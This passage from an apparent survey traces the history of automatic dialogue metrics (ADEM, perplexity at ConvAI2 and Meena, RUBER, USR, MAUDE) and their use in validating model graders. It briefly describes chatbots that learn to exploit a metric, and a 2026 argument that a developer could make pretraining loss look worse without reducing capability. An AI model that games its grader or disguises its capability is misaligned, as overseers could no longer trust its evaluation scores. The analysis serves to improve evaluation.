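The 4,104 replies came from the same four kinds of source as in the 2016 study: the keyword-matching program (TF-IDF), the neural retrieval program (the Dual Encoder), HRED and people, here crowdworkers. Other crowdworkers rated each reply's overall quality from 1 to 5. Lowe and colleagues had also tried asking how informative a reply was, but the raters agreed too little (a median kappa of 0.31, against 0.63 for overall quality). The team trained the metric on 2,872 of the rated replies, chose its settings using 616 and ran the final test on the other 616.

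ADEM first converts text into numbers with an encoder made of two recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary. One network reads the words of each message, and the other reads the message summaries in order. A few thousand ratings are far too few to teach a network English, so Lowe and colleagues first trained the encoder as part of a chatbot that predicted the next message in Twitter conversations. They then froze it and compressed its output to 50 numbers per text. This gives three lists of numbers: c for the conversation, r for the reference reply and r̂ for the reply to be scored. The score is:

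score = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

*Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) describes this as the sum of two metrics, one comparing the reply with the conversation and the other comparing it with the reference. M and N are 50-by-50 tables of weights, and α and β are constants that bring the initial scores into the range 1 to 5. Before training, M and N change nothing, so each comparison is a dot product, which multiplies two lists position by position and adds the results. Lists that point in similar directions have a large dot product.

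Suppose each list had only two numbers, with c = (2, 1), r = (1, 2), α = −4 and β = 4. A reply at (2, 2) has a dot product of 6 with both the conversation and the reference, so it scores (12 + 4)/4 = 4. A reply at (−1, 1) has dot products of −1 and 1, so it scores (0 + 4)/4 = 1.

Training adjusts M and N to reduce the squared difference between ADEM's scores and the human ratings, with a penalty for large weights. An error of three points counts nine times as much as an error of one. At the start of training, the scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.09 with the test ratings, so the encoder alone was no use for measuring quality.

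### Results on ADEM's own test set

After training, ADEM's scores had an item-level Spearman correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on the test set, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. Each reply had only one rating, so even a perfect predictor of average opinion would fall well short of 1, reaching about 0.8 if the raters' kappa of 0.63 is treated as a correlation. A version of ADEM that compared the reply only with the conversation, which BLEU ignores, reached 0.37, and one that compared it only with the reference reached 0.35.

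Lowe and colleagues also looked at 146 replies that people had rated 4 or 5 but that had scored very low on both BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L. After ADEM's scores were adjusted to have the same average and spread as the human ratings, 60 of these replies scored above 4. ADEM was therefore an improvement on word overlap for scoring single replies.

ADEM looked even better at the system level, where the four sources' average ADEM scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.954 with their average human ratings (p = 0.046). A metric unrelated to quality would have a 4.6% chance of producing a correlation at least this far from zero.

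This probability can be calculated from the distribution of the correlation r between two unrelated, normally distributed quantities measured on n systems. The documentation of SciPy, a scientific software library, gives its density as proportional to (1 − r²)^(n/2 − 2). With four systems, the exponent is zero, so every value of r from −1 to 1 is equally likely and the p-value is exactly 1 − |r|. Here that is 1 − 0.954, or 0.046. About one useless metric in 22 would have a correlation at least this strong, whether positive or negative.

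Four systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. SciPy calculates a confidence interval by converting r to arctanh(r), here 1.87, which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For four systems the standard error is 1, so the 95% interval runs from 1.87 − 1.96 to 1.87 + 1.96, or from about −0.09 to 0.999 when converted back to r. The interval includes zero although the p-value is below 0.05, because the method is only approximate for so few systems. With 20 systems, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.89 to 0.98.

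The four sources were also easy to rank. People rated the two retrieval programs low, HRED higher and human writers highest, and ADEM had trained on rated replies from all four. A metric that only identified a reply's source and gave it that source's average rating would have a system-level correlation of 1, even if it couldn't tell a source's good replies from its bad ones. A high correlation is equally weak evidence when a developer validates a model grader on a few familiar models of very different quality.

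### Replies from systems and datasets outside the training data

A metric is most useful for judging new chatbots, so Lowe and colleagues retrained theirs four times, leaving out one source's replies each time. The table gives the Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Source left out of training | Replies from that source | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.026 | 0.364 |
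| HRED | 0.151 | 0.393 |
| Human writers | 0.216 | 0.292 |
| Average | 0.145 | 0.364 |

Lowe and colleagues concluded that ADEM could generalise to every source except the Dual Encoder. They found the HRED result especially surprising, because without HRED's replies ADEM had trained only on sentences written by people. They also noted that, on the whole test set, leaving out one source gave a correlation barely lower than the 0.378 they got by leaving out a random quarter of the training replies. But roughly three quarters of that test set came from sources still in the training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well ADEM generalises to new chatbots.

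The p-values imply that each figure for an unseen source comes from about 154 replies, so chance could shift it by about 0.16 either way. The Dual Encoder may therefore not be a special case. The average is more reliable, with a margin of error of about 0.08, and is well below 0.364.

Part of this drop would occur even with a familiar source, because replies from one source vary less in quality than replies from all four, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. The narrower range probably can't explain the whole drop, though. The average Pearson correlation fell from 0.369 on the whole test set to 0.130 on the unseen source. By the standard formula for a narrowed range, that would require one source's ratings to be only a third as spread out as all the ratings together. Differences between the sources' averages would then account for almost 90% of the variation in ratings, which is hard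 to believe when two people rating the same reply agreed only moderately.

The rest of the drop may have occurred either because ADEM was worse at judging unfamiliar sources or because much of its overall correlation came from telling the sources apart. Lowe and colleagues did not report the fully trained ADEM's correlation within each source, which would help to decide between these explanations. Under either one, ADEM would be less reliable for comparing two versions of a new chatbot than its overall correlation suggests.

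The paper also left out a test on other data. Before publication, Lowe had run ADEM on the replies that Liu and colleagues collected for their 2016 study and found no correlation between its scores and the ratings. Lowe expected this for the technical Ubuntu conversations but not for the Twitter ones, which resembled ADEM's training data. With only 100 Twitter replies, a measured correlation of zero is consistent with a true value of perhaps 0.2, but not with 0.43.

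In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, Lowe recalls attributing the failure to differences in how the two teams had gathered their data. For instance, computer science students had rated the earlier replies, and crowdworkers had rated the later ones. Lowe also recalls dismissing the failure because ADEM did well on its own test set. Other researchers later told Lowe that ADEM worked poorly on their data too. Researchers call this kind of problem distribution shift, a difference between the outputs a metric was validated on and those it is used on.

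In a retrospective, Lowe partly blames the small dataset. But ADEM's correlation on its own test set was 0.400 with half the training data and only 0.414 with all of it. More ratings of replies from the same four sources would probably have added little, though replies from more chatbots, on more subjects, might have helped.

AutoJudge, another metric trained on human ratings, had the same trouble as ADEM. *On the Use of Linguistic Features* (2021) reports that it reached a correlation of 0.577 but was unstable and could not serve as a reward for training a chatbot. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) warns that a metric trained on ratings may overfit to the topics and chatbots in its data. If model graders overfit in the same way, they will be less accurate on a new model than on the models used to validate them, and the new model's score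 is usually the one that matters in a safety evaluation.

### Short replies and generic replies

Human raters gave shorter replies higher scores. Lowe and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 between length and rating on the test set, presumably omitting the minus sign. They suggest that short replies tend to be generic and so suit more conversations. In a retrospective, Lowe adds that the crowdworkers who wrote the human replies were paid little and had no reason to write more than the minimum. The human replies were the best in the dataset, so this also linked short replies with high scores.

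Early versions of ADEM did well by giving short replies high scores. To prevent this, Lowe and colleagues sorted the training replies into bins by rating and length, then repeated examples from the smaller bins so that each rating had a more even mix of lengths. This should have made length a weak predictor of rating.

The paper tests whether ADEM shares BLEU's preference for replies about as long as the reference. ADEM's average score was 2.07 for replies within six words of the reference's length and 2.02 for the others, a difference within chance. This shows that ADEM lacked that preference, but it doesn't rule out a preference for short replies in general.

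A student later ran that test with 84 handwritten replies in seven groups. Short relevant and short irrelevant replies both averaged 3.5. Long relevant replies averaged 3.1, long irrelevant ones 2.7, and "trash" 2.9. Each group contained only about a dozen replies, so the smaller differences may be noise, but a working metric would have scored the short irrelevant replies far below the short relevant ones. Lowe concluded that the rebalancing had probably not solved the problem.

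ADEM's high scores for generic replies are harder to call a mistake. Lowe and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that people often rate such replies highly, and that a metric trained on those ratings will too. They proposed removing information about length from the encoder's lists, or combining ADEM with a program that tries to tell chatbot replies from human ones. Comparing ADEM with more raters would not expose this fault, because the raters share the preference. Comparing a model grader with more human labels would likewise not expose a fault if those labels reward something the developer doesn't want.

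### Sai and colleagues alter the replies

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) took Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average, changed them in ways with a predictable effect on quality, and scored them again with ADEM. This let them test the metric without collecting new ratings for every reply.

| Reply given to ADEM | Average score | Scored above the original reply |
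|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Only the nouns | 2.73 | 51% |
| Some words repeated at random | 2.70 | 38% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| The conversation repeated back | 3.03 | |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

The original replies' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.34. A sound metric would also have given these replies similar scores, because they were all good, but it would have scored them near 5 and the reversed replies much lower.

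Reversing the words did change the scores of individual replies. The scores before and after had a Pearson correlation of 0.52, so ADEM was sensitive to word order. But reversing the words raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and the changes cancelled out in the average.

The equation probably explains the high score for repeating the conversation. Its first term rewards a reply whose list of numbers resembles the conversation's list, and a copy of the conversation resembles it most closely. People would rarely accept such a reply. The score of 3.03 is moderate on a scale to 5, but it is higher than the average for the real replies.

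Sai and colleagues then searched 470,000 tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. Their ADEM scores averaged 3.93, but people rated 250 of them 1.9 on average. In one conversation, somebody says they have two more years of high school. ADEM scored the reply "that is what sundays are for!" 3.6 and the real reply 2.4, while people rated them 1 and 5. A chatbot trained to raise its ADEM score could learn to produce replies that people rate poorly.

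This search is a harder test than a correlation on ordinary replies. In a random sample, a few absurd replies with high scores barely affect the correlation, but a search for the highest score will find them.

### Why ADEM's scores bunch together

Sai and colleagues trace the bunching to the scoring equation. For a given conversation and reference, ADEM multiplies each number in the reply's list by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In the two-number example, the replies at (2, 2) and (−1, 1) scored 4 and 1, so a reply halfway between them, at (0.5, 1.5), must score 2.5. If a bad reply lies between two good ones, the equation can't give it a lower score than both.

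They also found that the lists of numbers representing the replies pointed in similar directions. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each list and the average list, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Conicity was about 0.59 across 200,000 Twitter replies. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that multiplying lists together, as ADEM does, makes the lists lie close to one another and so leads to similar scores.

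This second argument is less convincing. Training on the human ratings changed M and N but not the encoder, so the scoring equation can't have made the encoder's lists more alike. Larger weights in M and N could also have spread the scores out, however similar the lists were. And the search through the tweets found replies with scores as high as 4.7, so the equation didn't confine ADEM to the middle of the scale.

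Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM's scores stayed too close to the average, and they blamed squared error. Suppose that, given the information ADEM has, a reply is equally likely to be rated 1 or 5. Predicting 5 gives a squared error of either 0 or 16, which averages 8. Predicting 3 always gives a squared error of 4, so training favours 3. More generally, if the information a metric has correlates with the ratings at 0.43, the linear predictions that minimise squared error have only 43% of the ratings' standard deviation.

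This explanation fits the design better. The average score of 2.75 is also close to 2.68, the average human rating in ADEM's own test set. But ADEM's average score on that test set was only 2.04, and squared error doesn't explain why it was so low.

Bunching alone does not make a metric worse at ranking replies, because doubling every score's distance from the average would spread the scores out without changing any correlation. ADEM's more serious fault was that it gave good and ruined replies the same average score, which no rescaling can fix.

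Some model graders could produce bunched scores for a similar reason. With Narayanan's probability-weighted scores, for example, a grader that assigns 50% probability each to 1 and 5 would output 3, the same score as a grader that assigns all its probability to 3. A developer can check whether middling scores reflect this kind of uncertainty by looking at the probability of each score, or by damaging some good replies, as Sai and colleagues did, and seeing whether their scores fall.

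## 2018 to 2020: perplexity as a measure of conversation

BLEU needs reference replies, and ADEM also needs thousands of human ratings. Perplexity needs only human-written text, and developers already compute it when they train a language model. It seemed to solve the earlier metrics' problems when Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that it tracked human ratings of Google's Meena chatbot almost perfectly. Other results from the same period show that this agreement held only under narrow conditions.

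### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, using the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. For a text of m words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(w_m)])

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability of word i given everything before it. Suppose a person wrote "I love scary films", and a model gave the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The average of their natural logarithms is −2.30, so the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity, 2.30 in this example, is called the cross-entropy loss, and models are usually trained to reduce it.

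Perplexity is calculated on words a person wrote, so it doesn't measure whether any particular reply from the chatbot is good. A developer could instead calculate how probable the chatbot's own reply is under some language model, but that favours stock phrases and repetition. Adiwardana and colleagues give an example with the question "Why do you like the ocean?" A search for the most probable replies returned ten, including "Why don't you like the ocean?" and several versions of "I don't like the ocean, I love it." Meena's model gave all ten a higher score than ten replies drawn at random from its predictions, which included "It's pretty and soothing." Many of the random replies were livelier and more informative.

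Perplexity also doesn't measure how often a model's best guess is right. Suppose two models each choose between two words, ten times. The first gives the right word a probability of 0.45 every time, so its best guess is always wrong, and its perplexity is 2.22. The second gives the right word 0.9 on nine occasions and 0.0001 on the tenth. Its best guess is right nine times out of ten, but the one confident mistake raises its perplexity to 2.76. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that a more confident model has to be correspondingly more accurate to get a better (lower) perplexity.

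Comparing models is harder still when their vocabularies differ. Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a second model splits "scary" into two tokens and gives the whole sentence the same probability as before, 0.0001. It has predicted the sentence equally well, but its perplexity is 6.3 instead of 10 because the calculation averages over five tokens instead of four. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) warns about this in its own results. Its smallest model had a perplexity of 25.6 with a vocabulary of 55,000 tokens, and a much larger one had 13.3 with 8,000. Some of that difference probably reflects better prediction, but we can't tell how much from the two perplexities. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, provided both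 models were tested on the same text.

### ConvAI2: the automatic winner loses to the sixth-placed team

The 2018 ConvAI2 contest tested perplexity alongside two other metrics. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva et al., 2019) describes the task as a first meeting between strangers. Each speaker received a short profile, such as "I am an artist" and "I have four children", and had to get to know the other.

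The organisers first scored 23 teams' chatbots on conversations between people. Perplexity measured how well a chatbot predicted the words of the human reply. Hits@1 was the percentage of cases in which it picked the human reply from a list that also contained 19 random ones. F1 measured word overlap by combining the share of the chatbot's words that appeared in the human reply with the share of the human reply's words that the chatbot used.

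Seven teams qualified for the human round and six took part. Crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each chatbot and rated how much they enjoyed each one, from 1 to 4. The table ranks the teams by these ratings. A dash means the team had no score on that metric.

| Team | Place in automatic round | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | – | 17.1 | 17.8 | 3.11 |
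| Hugging Face | 1 | 16.3 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 29.0 | – | 16.0 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 31.4 | – | 18.4 | 1.60 |

Hugging Face had the best score on all three metrics but came second in the human evaluation. ADAPT Centre had the second-best F1 and came last. Perplexity did better than F1, putting only one pair of the four teams it ranked in the wrong order. But a random ranking of four teams would do at least that well one time in six. Perplexity was also missing for 11 of the 23 entrants, including the winner. Dinan and colleagues thought there was too little data to calculate a proper correlation.

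They did find a likely reason for Hugging Face's defeat. Two annotators reread a sample of conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. Both preferred Lost in Conversation, and a common complaint about Hugging Face's chatbot was that it asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it began a reply with a question word 107 times, while people did so 12 times. None of the three metrics could detect this, because each tested the chatbot on one reply at a time, after a conversation written by two people. A question may be a good next reply, and the fault appears only when the chatbot asks several in a row. A model grader that receives isolated replies will miss this kind of fault too, while one that reads whole conversations at least has the information needed to detect it.

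The organisers found a cruder defect in F1. They built the sentence "i am you to do and your is like" from common words in the training data, and a program that always gave this reply scored 19.6, just above Hugging Face's 19.5 and higher than every other entry. For example, five of the sentence's nine words appear in the six-word reference "I like to ski, do you", which gives an F1 of 67 out of 100. Most references would match it far less well, but nearly all of them share a few words with it.

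Hits@1 could also reward chatbots for relying on word overlap, since a good reply often shares words with the message it answers. When the organisers added the other speaker's last message to the list of candidates, most of the chatbots they tested did worse because they tended to choose the copy, apparently having learned to rely on this overlap. ADEM later showed a similar weakness when it gave a repeated conversation a higher average score than real replies.

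### Meena's near-perfect correlation

Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Crowdworkers judged whether each of its replies made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other messages. The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. People talking to one another scored 86%.

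The team then trained many versions of the model, varying its size, design and length of training, and compared perplexity with SSA. When crowdworkers chatted freely with the versions, a straight line based on perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in their ratings (R² = 0.93). On a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings, R² was 0.94. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that better prediction might bring a chatbot up to the human SSA of 86%, although they said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

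This is strong evidence of system-level agreement, but only among closely related systems. All the versions learned from the same conversations and produced replies the same way, by generating 20 candidates and returning the most probable one. They differed mainly in how well they predicted text. The older chatbots in the study could not be included in the comparison. Mitsuku, which had won the Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation five times, had an SSA of 56% but no perplexity score.

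Changing how Meena chose its replies raised its SSA without changing its perplexity, because the underlying model stayed the same. Limiting each choice to the 40 most probable tokens, along with a small change in how randomly the program picked among them, raised SSA from 72% to 74%. About a third of conversations ended with the chatbot repeating itself. In one, it kept saying, with slight variations, that it would love to go to Japan, whatever the user typed. A hand-written rule that discarded candidates resembling earlier replies raised SSA to 79%. The final version also filtered out offensive replies. Together, these changes closed half of the gap between 72% and the human score.

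Generating 20 candidates instead of one had already added about 10 points. But with 400 candidates, the replies became less sensible, even though the program had more chances to find a highly probable one. So probability was useful for choosing among a few replies but less reliable for choosing among many. Sai and colleagues had found the same kind of weakness in ADEM when they searched for tweets with high scores.

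### Equal perplexity, unequal conversations

Later in 2020, Roller and colleagues at Facebook tested this more directly. They took one model with 2.7 billion parameters and changed only how it composed replies, which left its perplexity the same. In one version, the model could not end a reply before it reached 20 tokens. Human judges read conversations that each version had held with itself and chose the speaker they would rather talk to at length. They chose the version with the minimum length 83% of the time.

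The rule made a similar difference in conversations with people. Judges were split 50–50 between Facebook's chatbot and Meena without the rule, but 75% preferred Facebook's once it was applied. The average reply also grew from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, so some of the gain may reflect a preference for longer replies rather than better ones. Perplexity could not have predicted the gain in either case.

Roller and colleagues also found a case in which lower perplexity did not help. Their largest model, with 9.4 billion parameters, had lower perplexity than their 2.7-billion model on all four conversation datasets, and the two shared a vocabulary, so their scores were comparable. But judges preferred the smaller model in 56% of direct comparisons. That margin is narrow, and the larger model did about as well when judges chose the speaker who sounded more human, so the safer conclusion is only that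 the larger model was no more engaging.

Perplexity thus had the same limitation as BLEU, which had ranked variants of one translation system well but differently built systems badly. Perplexity doesn't account for any of the steps that turn a model's predictions into a finished reply, and people judge the finished reply. Model graders avoid this particular failure because they read the reply.

### A bot that answers "I don't know"

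A metric can also look better or worse than it is because researchers asked people the wrong question. Adiwardana and colleagues showed this with GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft that was plainly better at conversation.

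The crowdworkers' labels were correct, because "I don't know" is usually a sensible answer, but sensibleness alone is a poor measure of quality. A metric that agreed perfectly with these labels would have ranked GenericBot above DialoGPT.

Adding the question about specificity fixed that comparison. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT. But GenericBot still scored higher than XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular Mandarin chatbot, which got 31% in free conversation. The two tests differed too much for a strict comparison, and XiaoIce's designers had aimed for empathy and long-term engagement, which SSA doesn't cover. Even so, SSA overrates a program with only two replies, because half the score is for being sensible.

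ConvAI2's organisers had trouble with their human ratings too. Besides paying crowdworkers, they let volunteers chat with the bots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. So many conversations were senseless or offensive that the organisers discarded the volunteers' ratings.

### Perplexity compared with prompted graders

Perplexity is still a useful baseline for model graders. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss and colleagues (2025) gave several language models prompts with increasingly detailed instructions about the quality to judge. They also used a method without a prompt, which scored the text by its perplexity under the model. This is the second use of perplexity described above, in which the text comes from the system under evaluation.

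Detailed instructions improved agreement with human judgments only a little, and perplexity sometimes matched those judgments better than the prompted scores did, especially on writing quality. This is plausible because clumsy or ungrammatical text is improbable. If a grader with a long list of criteria agrees with people no better than perplexity does, its agreement is not evidence that it applied the criteria. It may only have given familiar-looking text higher scores, which would be a poor way to judge whether a fluent answer is safe or true.

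### The 2026 proposal to limit capability by perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) proposed a different role for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as a common measure for AI developers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. He did not say where the first limit should be.

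OpenAI published figures for 13 of its own models along with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, and since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times as fast as before.

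These figures describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later training. He also raises the old problem of comparing perplexity across vocabularies, since OpenAI changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

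Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but objected to basing a limit on it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his main figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Roller and colleagues had found both patterns on a small scale, with a large difference despite equal perplexity and no benefit from lower perplexity.

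Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be highly capable without using the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a "z" appeared, which would raise its perplexity. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

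It is uncertain how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this for open-weight reasoning models. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov, who wrote the paper, doubts the figure would hold exactly, especially if a cap left later training as the only way to improve. Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties, and he never suggested relying on perplexity alone.

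This dispute is about capability, not alignment. Kaplan notes that models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless during reinforcement learning, and a model's pretraining loss is fixed before that stage begins. A developer could train one copy of a model to answer honestly and another to deceive its users, and both would have the same pretraining loss.

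## 2018 to 2022: metrics without reference replies, and chatbots trained to please them

After ADEM, researchers trained metrics on ordinary conversations, without human ratings and often without reference replies. These metrics often matched human judgments better than BLEU did, but one gave near-perfect scores to a chatbot that answered almost every message with the same question about a car.

### Learning from real and random replies

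A neural network can learn to score replies without human ratings. It reads a message and a reply and outputs a score. Training raises the scores of real replies, such as "I'd love to, what's on?" in answer to "Do you fancy a film tonight?", and lowers the scores of lines picked at random from other conversations, such as "My printer is out of ink". Once trained, the network needs only the conversation and the reply.

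Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, trained a network this way on 1.4 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum. For each message, training reduces this quantity:

loss = max(0, Δ − s(real) + s(random))

Here s is the network's score and Δ is a margin chosen in advance. With a margin of 0.5, a real reply at 0.7 and a random one at 0.4 give a loss of 0.2, so training pushes the two scores further apart. If the random reply scored 0.1 instead, the loss would be zero and training on that pair would not change the network.

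RUBER is only partly reference-free, because one of its two parts compares the reply with a reference using word embeddings. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) and *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) introduced metrics that use no reference. Both teams started from language models already trained on large collections of English text.

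One part of USR hides each word of the reply in turn and measures how well a language model predicts it. Another part outputs the probability that the reply is real and not random. Mehri and Eskenazi expected generic replies to score about 0.5 on this second part. If training uses equal numbers of real and random replies, the most accurate probability is

p = f(here) / (f(here) + f(anywhere))

where f(here) is how often the reply follows this conversation and f(anywhere) is how often it occurs in the data as a whole. "I don't know" is roughly as common after one message as after another, so p is about 0.5. A reply nine times as common here as elsewhere gets 0.9. For a reply that never occurs in the data, both frequencies are zero and the formula gives no answer, so the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

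Mehri and Eskenazi used human ratings only to decide how much weight each part should have in the overall score.

Sinha and colleagues trained their metric, MAUDE, on more kinds of bad reply. Some were well formed but belonged to other conversations. Others were the real reply with its words shuffled, repeated or partly deleted. When they trained MAUDE only on the damaged replies, it gave random replies an average score of 0.97, against 0.99 for real ones. When they trained it only on the well-formed bad replies, real replies averaged 0.79 and replies with missing words 0.73. When they trained it on both, random replies and replies with missing words averaged about 0.6, and real replies 0.91. MAUDE learned to reject the kinds of bad reply in its training data and was much less sensitive to others.

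### Reported agreement with people

Tao and colleagues had nine volunteers rate replies from two chatbots. The average of RUBER's two scores had item-level Spearman correlations with the ratings of 0.49 and 0.45 for the two chatbots, close to the correlations of 0.50 and 0.47 between human raters. The score that needs no reference reply reached 0.43 and 0.42 by itself.

USR's correlations with human ratings were 0.42 on Topical-Chat, which contains conversations about interesting facts, and 0.47 on PersonaChat, the basis for ConvAI2's data. (The 0.48 in the paper's abstract is for the real-or-random part alone.) Human raters agreed with each other considerably more, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.66. At the system level, USR had a Spearman correlation of 1 on both datasets, but Topical-Chat had only five sources of replies and PersonaChat only four. Four of the five on Topical-Chat were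 the same model with different settings, and the fifth was human writers.

MAUDE's scores agreed less closely with human judgments. Sinha and colleagues averaged the scores over whole conversations with 28 versions of a chatbot and compared them with people's answers to eight questions. The correlations averaged 0.24, ranging from −0.04 for how well the chatbot avoided repeating itself to 0.73 for how inquisitive it was. In one failure the team presented, MAUDE did not detect duplicated utterances. They still proposed training chatbots on its score, because it rates every reply immediately.

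### The best metric changes with the dataset

Each team had chosen its own test data. Yeh and colleagues compared 23 metrics on ten datasets, and the table gives some of their item-level Spearman correlations. GRADE and DEB are two more metrics trained on real and unsuitable replies, while METEOR is the older translation metric.

| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Twitter |
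|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| RUBER | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| MAUDE | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| GRADE | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Nine of the ten datasets had ratings of single replies, and seven metrics came first on at least one of those nine. Most metrics did best on the data their developers had used. Yeh and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data and partly to developers adjusting a metric's design and settings until it worked on their own test.

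The subject of the conversations can't be the whole explanation. USR's correlation was 0.06 on the DailyDialog set in the table but 0.64 on another set of everyday conversations from the same collection. The replies in the second set came from people and an older, simpler chatbot, so good and bad ones were easy to tell apart, while those in the first set came from two stronger programs. Different people rated the two sets, which may also have contributed to the gap.

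USR's perfect system-level agreement did not hold on other datasets either. Its Spearman correlation was 0.15 on a dataset with 11 systems and 0.13 on one with 20. Another metric, FlowScore, reached 0.90 on the 20 systems, so an automatic metric could rank that many chatbots. But its correlation on single conversations in the same data was only 0.14, and it did poorly on most other datasets.

Averaging all the metrics gave correlations of 0.47 on Topical-Chat and 0.53 on PersonaChat, better than any single metric, but only 0.15 on the harder DailyDialog set. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between metrics, so an error that most of them share remains.

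### Irrelevant replies that share words with the conversation

One error they shared came from the random replies. To expose it, a team that included two of the researchers who had tested ADEM built a dataset called DailyDialog++, described in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020). For each of about 11,400 conversations, annotators wrote five relevant replies and five irrelevant ones that reused words or ideas from the conversation. In one conversation, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake" and claims to manage 30 a minute. An irrelevant reply is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

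The metrics had to label each reply relevant or irrelevant, and guessing would be right half the time. The first two columns of figures show accuracy when the only bad replies used in training were random ones. The last column shows accuracy after Sai and colleagues added bad replies that share words with the conversation.

| Metric | Relevant or random | Relevant or word-sharing | Relevant or word-sharing, after training on both |
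|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 75% | 60% | 87% |
| RUBER | 78% | 65% | 84% |
| RUBER-Large | 82% | 69% | 87% |
| DEB | 88% | 67% | 93% |

The cause is that random replies are too easy to reject. Suppose 90% of real replies are on the same subject as the conversation, but only 10% of random ones are. A network that checks only the subject will be right 90% of the time in training. If every irrelevant reply in a test is on the right subject, the network will accept them all. It will still accept 90% of the relevant replies, so its overall accuracy will be 45%. The metrics in the table scored higher, so they had learned something besides the subject.

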